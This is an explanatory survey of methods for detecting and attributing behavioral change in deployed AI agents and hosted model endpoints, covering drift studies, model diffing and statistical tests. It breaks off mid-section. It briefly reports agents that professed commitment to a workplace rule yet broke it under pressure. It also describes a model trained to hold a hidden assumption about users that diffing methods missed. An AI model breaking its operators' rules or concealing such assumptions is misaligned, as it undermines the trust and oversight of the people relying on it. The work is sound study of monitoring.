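# Measuring behavioral change in deployed AI agents whose underlying models keep changing

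## What can change in a deployed agent, and what it means to attribute a change

A deployed agent is a language model in real use, together with the software, instructions, tools and memory through which it acts. A coding agent, for example, takes a request in plain English, searches a code repository, reads and edits files, and runs the tests. Several parties can change what an agent does, often without the others knowing. The provider trains the model and usually runs it on its own servers. A developer, who may work for another company, writes the program around the model, and the user adds instructions and corrections. Researchers who measure behavioral change use records and experiments to try to work out whether an agent now acts differently and which change was responsible.

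Suppose a coding agent used to read about eight files before its first edit and now reads about four. On Monday its user told it to stop exploring and get on with the fix. On Wednesday an automatic job merged some of the notes in its memory and deleted others. On Thursday the model's provider shipped an update. Any of these could have caused the change, though the update is the easiest to suspect because it was announced. The user had asked for almost exactly this behavior, and the memory job could have deleted a note about which configuration files to check first. That week's bugs may also have been small and needed less reading.

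### The parts

The table lists what can change in a deployed agent. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages its context. The system prompt is the standing instruction that the harness sends with every request, and the operator is whoever runs the agent.

| Part | Who changes it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | The provider, by releasing and retiring versions; the operator, by choosing another model | A model name, which may or may not identify one fixed version |
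| Serving software and hardware | The provider, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Very little, apart from occasional notices |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The operator, where the provider allows it | The values the operator sets, but seldom the provider's defaults |
| Harness and system prompt | The developer | A version number for installed software; often nothing for a hosted service |
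| Tools | The developer, the user, and the outside companies behind each tool | The list of tools, but rarely a change inside one |
| Memory | The agent, the user, automatic clean-up jobs | The stored text, if the product displays it |
| User instructions and corrections | The user | Everything, though people forget what they typed |
| Mix of tasks and users | Nobody in particular | A pattern in the logs, for anyone who sorts them |

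People tend to look at the first row and neglect the fourth. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two harnesses on 300 software tasks. In Mini-SWE-Agent, an open-source harness that works through shell commands, the agent rewrote a near-duplicate of an earlier script 2.54 times per task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, it did so 0.43 times. Claude Code's built-in instructions forbid new files unless they are absolutely necessary, which probably explains part of the gap. The harness is not the only difference, because Claude Code also hands some work to a smaller model. Still, running Mini-SWE-Agent with two other models raised the rate only to 3.20 and 4.29, a smaller proportional change than the one between harnesses.

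The same study counted how often agents re-read code they had already seen. Claude Code re-read code just before or after an edit 56 times, while the Mini-SWE-Agent setups did so between 274 and 374 times. Claude Code's editing tool returns the updated code, whereas a shell edit may return nothing, so the agent opens the file again to check. A developer could therefore cut an agent's file reads just by making its editing tool return more. Claude Code also sends subagents (helper agents with their own context) to explore the repository, and about half of its redundant reads came from the main agent re-reading what a subagent had read. If a new release delegated more of the exploration, a log of the main agent alone might show fewer reads even if the whole system read just as much.

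Providers also change hosted harnesses and serving software while customers are using them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), on September 25 the company fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. On October 30 it changed the harness it runs for customers so that compaction, the shortening of a long conversation to fit the model's context, happens in the background by default. OpenAI announced both changes to developers, but people using products built on these services might not have heard of either. For those who had not, the changes were silent updates, which are changes to the model, its serving software or the harness that users do not learn of when they happen.

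How a model is served can affect its performance, even when anyone can download the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently at different providers, which is consistent with differences in prompt templates, numerical precision and serving software. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a measurement in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. That is an extreme case, but the shift is larger than many differences between successive models.

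Tallam (2026) observes that a reviewer can read what an agent has stored in memory without knowing how strongly it will shape later decisions. The observation comes from *Layered Mutability*, a framework that sorts an agent's changeable parts into five layers. Memory's influence can be considerable. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), stored memories alone changed how agents used their tools in every model tested.

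### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a model version with a fixed identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect from one snapshot to another. An agent configured with an alias can change models without anyone editing its configuration.

A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias that can move. Before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in each snapshot's identifier, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and offered the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias. It typically pointed such aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release. From the 4.6 generation on, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself the snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name. OpenAI's chat-latest is meant to move to new snapshots. OpenAI updated it on October 7 and again on November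 24, 2026, so an agent set to chat-latest in September had run on three snapshots by the end of November.

Even a true snapshot fixes less than users may assume. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each identifier but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model behaves unexpectedly. That is sensible advice for a developer who sends the model the same bare prompt every day, but it omits most of the possible causes of change in an agent that has a memory and a user who corrects it.

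Some providers offer partial help in tracking changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and has exposed a field called system_fingerprint that helps developers track changes on OpenAI's side. A new fingerprint shows when something changed, but not what changed.

### Behavior and capability

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, define runtime behavior as the observable actions an agent takes during execution, such as reading files before the first edit, running tests and asking the user questions. An agent's description of itself is poor evidence of these actions. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked agents built on three models how they would handle pressure to break a workplace rule, then put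 them under that pressure. Every agent professed strong commitment to the rule in every run, but in the standard setup they broke it in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs, depending on the model.

A model's behavior can change a lot while its capability, meaning what it can do under suitable prompting, stays the same. The 2023 essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* made this point about a widely shared finding that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognizing prime numbers. The original test used only primes. The essay added composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", in most cases without checking for divisors. The model's ability to tell primes from composites was as poor in June as in March, but its default guess had changed.

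The agent in the puzzle may likewise be as able as ever to understand a large repository, and one sentence of instruction might restore its old reading habit. This is worth testing early because the result shows the user how much work a fix would take. The essay also concedes that the distinction is little comfort to someone whose prompts have stopped working.

Behavior can also change while success rates stay flat. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail scorer gives the same mark to very different sequences of actions, so steady scores may not show that behavior is steady. An agent that reads four files and passes the tests scores the same as one that reads eight and also passes, so detecting that difference requires counting file reads.

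### Why identical requests give different outputs

An agent's behavior on a task can be written as a function of its parts plus chance:

B = f(W, V, S, H, T, M, U, X, R)

W stands for the weights, V for the serving software and hardware, S for the settings, H for the harness and system prompt, T for the tools, M for memory, U for the user's instructions, X for the task, including the state of the repository the agent works in, and R for randomness. The function runs as a loop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a version in which the model produces text, the harness turns the text into an action, the action returns an observation, and the observation becomes part of the next step's input. A small difference early on can therefore grow over later steps.

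Some of R is deliberate. At each step the model assigns a score z to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

In this formula T is the temperature, not the tools. It controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible actions. Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-support agent with four possible next actions, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top action, looking up the order, has a probability of 86.9 percent at temperature 0.5, 63.7 percent at 1 and 45.3 percent at 2. The software then picks an action at random according to these probabilities. In a chatbot the random choice might change a phrase, but in this agent, at temperature 1, more than a third of runs begin with something other than looking up the order.

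As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability, and at zero the software usually just picks that token. Even then, identical requests can produce different outputs. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

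The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, so other customers' traffic can slightly affect the agent's behavior. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 outputs then matched. This made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26. Batching is also not the only cause of divergence. *Same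 Request, Different Answer* found that outputs still diverged when every request was sent alone, because of the reuse of cached computation.

Operators cannot always turn off the deliberate randomness in sampling. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature. It also doesn't return logprobs (the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens), which would reveal small shifts before they showed up in the text.

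### The noise floor

Two runs differ even when nothing has changed, so a difference between last month and this month means little until someone has measured the noise floor, which is the difference between two runs of the same setup.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary when the settings stay the same. It tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times on a benchmark of 500 software tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, as the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points in one setup and exceeded 1.5 in others. Runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

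A standard deviation of 1.5 points for one run implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 for the difference between two, so two single runs of an unchanged agent will routinely differ by up to about four points. Averaging ten runs on each side shrinks that range to about 1.3 points. This calculation assumes that the repeated runs sample every source of noise. Ten runs in one quiet hour will miss variation caused by server load, so spreading them over days is safer.

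Other work suggests the problem is general. In the experiments of *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54 percent of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was run-to-run noise rather than an effect of the configuration. Counts of particular actions seem to be noisier than success rates. Hu and colleagues repeated each baseline setup three times to estimate noise floors for success and cost. They found behavior-level measures noisier, so they treated changes in those measures only as clues to mechanism. A noise floor estimated for the pass rate therefore can't be used for the number of files read.

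The floor is itself an estimate. Kang and colleagues reran each agent in a fresh session and found that its rate of rule-following changed by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Swapping the model changed the rate by 3.3, 2.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the pair of models, and they counted the first two as real changes. The 3.3-point change looks reasonably safe. The 2.5-point change could easily be noise, because its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points and the intervals for the reruns extend to about 3 points in either direction.

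### Attribution

People often conflate four questions: whether behavior changed, when, by how much, and why. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition for the first: a behavioral shift has occurred when a chosen measure moves between successive versions by more than a threshold set in advance. In the paper's example, successive versions of a medical chatbot recommend emergency care in 85, 90 and then 20 percent of urgent cases. With a threshold of ten points, only the drop from 90 to 20 counts as a shift. The threshold must exceed the noise floor, and it should also reflect how large a change must be to matter, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes detectable.

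Knowing when a change happened narrows the list of possible causes, but not by much if three of them fall in the same week. An estimate of the change's size needs a margin of error. Neither the date nor the size answers the fourth question, what caused the change. A drop from eight files to four on Thursday afternoon could equally come from a provider update or from a memory job that finished on Wednesday night and first affected Thursday's tasks.

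To answer "why" is to make a comparison with something that did not happen. The effect of the memory clean-up is the difference between what the agent did and what it would have done, on the same tasks, had its memory stayed as it was and everything else changed as it did. With 0 for the old state of a part and 1 for the new, and averaging over the randomness R:

effect of M = average f(W1, V1, S1, H1, T1, **M1**, U1, X1, R) − average f(W1, V1, S1, H1, T1, **M0**, U1, X1, R)

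*DriftGuard* (2026) applies this idea to single memories. It compares pairs of runs that differ by an intervention on the memory, and records separately whether the agent chose a different tool, gave the tool different arguments, or changed the order or set of its calls.

Effects defined this way need not add up to the total change. In an invented example, the old model reads eight files without the user's correction and seven with it, while the new model reads eight without it and four with it, perhaps because it follows instructions more strictly. Undoing only the update raises the count from four to seven, so the update accounts for three of the four missing files. Undoing only the correction raises it from four to eight, so the correction accounts for all four. Starting from the old setup, however, the update alone would have changed nothing, and the correction alone would have removed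 one file. The remaining three are an interaction, the part of a combined effect that appears only when both causes are present. Dividing it between the update and the correction requires a further convention for assigning credit.

An investigator also needs to specify exactly what is held fixed. Many harnesses save a user's correction to memory so that it carries into later sessions. Restoring Monday morning's backup would then undo both the correction and Wednesday's clean-up, so the investigator would measure their combined effect. To isolate the effect of the clean-up, the investigator needs a backup made after the correction but before the clean-up ran.

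Some of these comparisons are impossible because the old state can't be restored. An operator can restore old notes, reinstall an old harness, and call an old model snapshot for as long as the provider offers it, but nobody outside the provider can restore last week's serving software or load. In those cases, the comparison has to use a substitute, such as similar agents that never received the update or the agent's own earlier trend. Any other difference between the substitute and the real agent adds error to the estimate.

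## Asking the same questions of successive model versions

Anyone can send the old and new versions of a model the same questions and compare the answers, as long as the provider keeps the old snapshot available. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its most widely repeated result was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent. A later version of the paper used different questions on the same snapshots and reported a fall from 84.0 percent to 51.1 percent.

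### The 2023 comparison

The first version of the paper covered four tasks, and the later version covered eight. Chen and colleagues sent each question as a plain user message, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit randomness. The table shows the later version's results in percent, with March first and June second.

| Task | What counted | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
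|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 questions) | Correct answer | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 |
| Counting "happy numbers", defined by a digit rule (500) | Correct answer | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Answered directly | 97.6 → 22.1 | Rose about 2 points |
| Code for easy programming problems (50) | Ran as written and passed the tests | 52.0 → 10.0 | 22.0 → 2.0 |
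| Questions for an agent that searches Wikipedia | Exact match | 1.2 → 37.8 | Fell almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answer | 86.6 → 82.4 | Fell 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | Rose about 2 points | Rose about 2 points |

The paper also recorded how often the two versions answered the same question differently, which can reveal more than a change in the average. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. At most 8.2 percent of the answers could have gone from right to wrong, and at most 4.0 percent from wrong to right. Someone who had relied on the March version for one of those questions would care about the change even if the overall score had stayed the same.

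The researchers ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5 to measure how much its answers varied by chance. Between the two runs, 2.8 percent of answers differed for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. Between March and June, 27 percent differed, far more than randomness explains. The main measure for this task, the share of questions answered, hardly changed for GPT-3.5, so it would not have revealed the difference.

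### Why the prime-number scores differ

All 500 numbers tested in the first version of the paper were prime, a flaw that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. Without checking any of the numbers, a model would score 100 percent on such a test by always answering "prime" and 0 by always answering "composite." If half the numbers were composite, it would score 50 percent either way.

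For the later version, Chen and colleagues kept 500 primes and added 500 composites, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000.

| | Primes only | Half primes, half composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100 | 50 |
| Always answers "composite" | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4 | 51.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8 | 76.2 |

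GPT-4's June result is almost exactly what always giving the same answer would produce. It called 499 of the 500 composites and 488 of the 500 primes composite, so it got 511 of 1,000 answers right, or 51.1 percent. The 12 primes it got right are 2.4 percent of 500, the same score as in the first version.

The March result is harder to interpret. A score of 84 percent rules out a model that always answers "prime". If the March version again got 97.6 percent of the primes right, it must also have got about 70 percent of the composites right. Yet the same snapshot had classified nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's 500 composites as prime.

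The difference between the two sets of composites probably accounts for most of this. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues did not exclude these numbers. Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, 11,401, or 67 percent, are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score 100 percent on the primes and about 67 percent on the composites. Its average would be 83.7 percent, close to the March version's score of 84.0 percent.

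This doesn't prove that the March version judged numbers by their last digits. Some of its published answers work through a list of divisors and give a quotient for each. Others list the divisors and then state that none of them divides the number, which Narayanan and Kapoor regarded as pretending to check. Chen and colleagues read a sample of eight answers by hand and found the reasoning mostly sound and seven conclusions correct. The model correctly rejected 16,450 as even and 9,175 as a multiple of 5, but it wrongly concluded that 4,323 was not divisible by 3 (3 × 1,441 = 4,323). Separate scores for composites with small and large factors would have helped greatly to settle the question.

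The later version of the paper does establish that GPT-4's response to a request to reason changed between March and June. In March, adding an instruction to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent. In June, the same instruction raised it only from 51.0 to 51.1 percent, and the average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4, the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this too. The June version had stopped writing out its working when asked in this way, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. It remains unclear whether it could still do the working under a differently worded prompt, because the paper compared only a prompt with the instruction and one without it.

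### Correct answers marked wrong

The coding result had a different problem. By June, GPT-4 had begun to put its code between marks that chat windows use to format code. The prompt had asked for code only, and the testing website could not run the extra characters. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the newer model was penalized for trying to be more helpful. Chen and colleagues later removed the surrounding text and scored the code again. GPT-4's score then rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June, whereas the original scoring had shown a 42-point fall.

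With only 50 problems, that rise is uncertain. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a margin of about 19 points either way, so the June version may not have been better at programming. The change in formatting is much clearer. Software that passes a model's output straight to an interpreter would have broken in June, even though the code inside the marks was at least as good.

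Strict scoring also affects the paper's evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. In one test, the model had to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its score dropped from 99.5 percent to 0.5 percent because the June version capitalized the first letter, although it did use the brackets.

Formatting seems to explain at least part of the newer GPT-4 version's gain on the Wikipedia test, from 1.2 to 37.8 percent. The test ran GPT-4 inside an agent from LangChain, an open-source library, whose harness required each of the model's messages to name an action in a set format. In the paper's example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so the harness returned an error. With a more forgiving parser, the improvement between the same two models might have been much smaller.

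A further difficulty with reusing a test is that a model may have seen the answers in training, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted in an October talk. They cited a coding benchmark on which GPT-4 got perfect results for problems published before September 5, 2021 and zero for later ones. Chen and colleagues avoided this by choosing recent programming problems, whose first public solutions dated from December 2022. They released all their prompts and responses so that others could check the work, but this also made the material available as training data for later models. A tester who wants to follow many versions should therefore keep some questions private.

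### What two named versions can show

Chen and colleagues wrote that the behavior of the "same" service can change substantially in a short time. That is true for someone who uses an alias. But they compared two snapshots with different dated identifiers, so they didn't test whether the March snapshot itself behaved differently in June than in March. Testing that would require putting the same questions to one dated identifier on several dates.

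Comparing named versions makes it easier to attribute a change in behavior to the release. While both snapshots are available, a tester can query them on the same afternoon with identical prompts, no stored memory and no user corrections, so the release is the main difference. But a release may include more than new weights. GPT-4 answered 21 percent of the sensitive questions in March and 5 percent in June, and Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer. From outside, they could not tell whether the cause was a separate filter or a change in the model's training.

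### Daily questions during the 2024 election

Comparing only two versions doesn't show when a change reached users or whether other changes came in between. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the same survey almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 forms, some with an opening such as "I am a Democrat" or a request to cite sources. Another 32 questions from standard benchmarks brought the survey to 12,638 prompts. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the study collected more than 16 million responses. The team spent about $33,500 and used another $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, or roughly $400 a day in total. An operator who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can use far cheaper statistical tests.

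The design had two ways of separating changes in the models from changes in the world. First, eight of the models had no web access, so a sudden, lasting change in their answers could not come from reading about a debate or a new poll. News could still affect them indirectly, since a provider might tighten its safeguards after a political event. Second, the survey mixed questions whose answers should change with the news, such as who would win, with questions whose answers should not, such as how the Electoral College works. The benchmark questions, on subjects such as arithmetic and medicine, were unrelated to the election.

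To compare thousands of free-text answers, Cen and colleagues used a small language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. For each question they averaged the embeddings over the whole study, then measured how far each day's answer lay from that average:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the day's embedding and v is the average. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A lasting change in the answers should appear as a step in the plotted distances.

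This measure can miss a change near the middle of the study. If a model gives one answer for a fraction f of the study and another from then on, and their embeddings have equal length, the height of the step is roughly |1 − 2f| times the distance between the two answers. A change exactly halfway through produces no step, because the average lies midway between the old and new answers. A change in early September or early October would have shown at about a quarter of its full size, and one on September 24, a week after the midpoint, at about a ninth. Measuring from a fixed reference, such as the first week's answers, would avoid this.

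Even so, the plots show a clear step for GPT-4o on October 2. The team had deliberately used the alias gpt-4o, which switched from the May 13 snapshot to the August 6 snapshot between October 2 and 3. No other model's answers shifted at that point. OpenAI's *Reminder* (2024), a post on its developer forum, had announced the switch two days earlier and explained how to stay on the old snapshot. Attributing the step to the new snapshot is well supported because the dates of the step, the alias change and the announced switch all match. A segmented regression, which allows the level and trend of a series to change at a known date, could estimate the size of the effect.

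On September 3, the answers of several Claude and GPT models shifted at the same time, and Cen and colleagues found no cause. The shift was prominent in answers to prediction and exit-poll questions but absent from some other categories, including the election process. The changes were mild. Before the shift, when asked how the vote would split by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began by stating that an accurate prediction was not possible. Afterward, it tended to begin by apologizing for being unable to predict the result. The meaning was nearly the same, but small differences like this persisted across many questions.

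Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, so it would be quite a coincidence if both had changed their models on the same day. A change in the team's own software seems at least as likely. According to a footnote in the paper, the endpoint the team used for Perplexity, a search-based service, also changed on September 3, and the team queried Perplexity in the same way as the models without web access. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the team had given a search tool ran through different software, and neither showed the September 3 step. However, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro didn't shift, although it ran through the same software as the models that did, but its answers varied so much from day to day that a small step would have been hard to see. A dated log of every edit to the team's software might have settled the question.

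There is also no clear explanation for an abrupt change on September 24 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions about the current state of the election. For this model, the team had specified a dated snapshot, so if Anthropic caused the change, the model's behavior changed while its name stayed the same. The 2023 comparison could not test for this. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of a few small changes in wording, and the study had no independent record of any change Anthropic made that day.

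Answers also varied from day to day without any abrupt shift. This puzzled Cen and colleagues, who had set the temperature to zero and assumed that this ruled out randomness in the model. Rounding differences between server batches, which Thinking Machines Lab later demonstrated, are a plausible cause.

Another step came from the study's design. To save money, the team cut off every answer after 128 tokens. The models with a search tool often began by restating the question and were cut off before answering it. In mid-October, GPT-4o with search began to produce more of these incomplete answers, and its series jumped. The cutoff could also hide changes, because answers that end before addressing the question all look alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search showed no step in September, which weakens the case for blaming the team's software, but the cutoff may have hidden one.

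### Searching for differences nobody thought to test

A fixed set of questions can reveal only the kinds of change it covers. In a newer group of methods, the tester gives two models the same varied prompts and uses another language model to look for consistent differences between the replies.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two models' replies to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge model then tested each hypothesis on 500 fresh prompts. The researchers measured frequency, the share of prompts on which the described behavior appeared, separately from accuracy, the share of those cases in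 which the hypothesis identified the right model. One hypothesis, that a model gave harmful advice, had an accuracy of 100 percent and a frequency of 3.4 percent. A single combined score could have made this rare but reliable difference look like a common but unreliable one.

The method revealed undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The stable version tended to write in a conversational, narrative style, while a preview from September 2025 used more headings, tables and mathematical notation. Kempf and colleagues then counted the tables directly and found them in 0.7 percent of the stable version's replies and 13.9 percent of the preview's. This kind of follow-up is worth copying because a direct count doesn't depend on another language model's judgment.

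In the same study, the researchers tested a model that had been further trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was female. Neither their method nor a rival one, which compares the internal features active in a separate reader model, detected the assumption. Both detected side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption, and even on those it rarely did. More suitable prompts might have exposed the assumption, but the tester would have had to suspect it first.

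Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, took more care to avoid false alarms. Their software groups prompts by topic and writes one hypothesis for each group from about 20 pairs of replies. A second language model then receives the hypothesis and a fresh reply, but is not told which model wrote the reply, and scores how well it fits each model's description. The researchers accept a hypothesis if these scores separate the two models better than chance would. Testing 135 hypotheses at the usual 5 percent level would produce about seven false findings even if the models were identical, so they applied a correction that aims to keep false findings to 5 percent of those accepted.

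As a check, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona and compared it with an unmodified copy. In all 144 runs, at least one hypothesis drawn from prompts on other subjects identified the persona. However, the personas were large changes. On a standard measure of how well the scores separate two models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.94 for the personas but between 0.58 and 0.74 for three real modifications. The next table shows how many hypotheses survived for each real modification, averaged over three runs. The prompt sets covered personality and values (135 hypotheses), descriptions of people and groups (50) and common misconceptions (15).

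| Modification | Personality and values | People and groups | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's written reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edits to stored facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

After one factual edit about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model began to bring up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in replies on unrelated subjects, and it described entertainers as political figures. A conventional test, which measured only whether the model leaned toward "yes" or "no" on personality questions, showed almost no change. The Harry Potter training had no detectable effect on responses to the personality prompts, but on prompts about people and groups the model more often left blanks or got facts wrong. A tester who used only the personality prompts would have missed these side effects.

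A hypothesis that survives can help tell the two models apart, but Pope and colleagues caution that parts of it may be inaccurate. They also note that the method examines typical replies and may miss rare failures. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents, which is cheap enough to run the method on every new snapshot. Running it on two batches of replies from the same version would show how often it reports a difference where none exists.

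Both methods compare individual replies, each to a single prompt. To detect a change such as a coding agent reading fewer files, a tester would also have to give the methods the agent's record of actions.

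## Statistical tests that detect silent changes at an API

An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model, and an endpoint is one provider's network address for one named model. Comparing two named snapshots can't reveal a change that a provider makes behind a single name. To find one, a tester can send an endpoint the same prompts at two different times and ask whether both batches of output could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, stated it for language models as a choice between two hypotheses:

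no change: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test

change: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one prompt x

P(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x when the tester collects the first batch, and Q(y | x) is that probability when the tester collects the second. The batches are evidence of a change only if replies differ more between batches than within them.

A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5 percent, and then look for a test with high power, one that detects a large share of real changes.

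### The permutation test

Suppose an endpoint answered the same prompt four times last week, in 21, 23, 24 and 26 words, and four times this week, in 15, 17, 18 and 22 words. The average fell by 5.5 words, from 23.5 to 18. If nothing changed, the labels "last week" and "this week" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the eight numbers into two groups of four was equally likely.

The eight answers can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and in four of these the averages differ by 5.5 words or more. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing changed, is therefore 4/70, or 5.7 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. If the 22-word answer had been 20 words long, only two of the 70 divisions would have matched the observed difference, and the p-value would have been 2.9 percent. With ten answers on each side there are 184,756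 divisions, so software usually tries a random selection of them.

The permutation test requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, and the tester can replace the difference in averages with any other measure. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the test's false-alarm rate is exact because the observations are interchangeable when nothing has changed.

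Real API data can violate this condition. Requests sent within one minute may all run under the same server load, and the test may then report a change when only the load differed. Spreading the requests out over time reduces this risk, as it does when measuring the noise floor.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test compares whole replies. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt at temperature 1.

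The test measures the similarity k of two replies to the same prompt by the share of positions at which they have the same token. It then combines the similarities within and between the batches into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If two old replies agree at 30 percent of positions on average, as do two new replies, but an old and a new reply agree at only 27 percent, the MMD is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.06. It would be zero if all three averages were equal. A permutation test can then show whether 0.06 is more than chance would produce.

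With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against watermarked models and quantized models, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save space. It was much weaker at detecting a move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the mildest of these changes. Gao and colleagues also trained a model briefly on computer code, and the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. Training on one subject can therefore detectably change replies about another, so a monitor need not guess which subject an update will affect.

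"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 with the weights that Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of replies than Meta's weights did. Replies from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model were about as far from those of Meta's weights as replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were. The comparison doesn't show whether any endpoint changed over time. To test for that, a tester would use the endpoint's own earlier replies as the reference.

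### Logprob tracking

A sampled token reveals only which option the model happened to pick. Its logprobs show how probable the leading options were, so they provide much more information per request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on them that works as follows:

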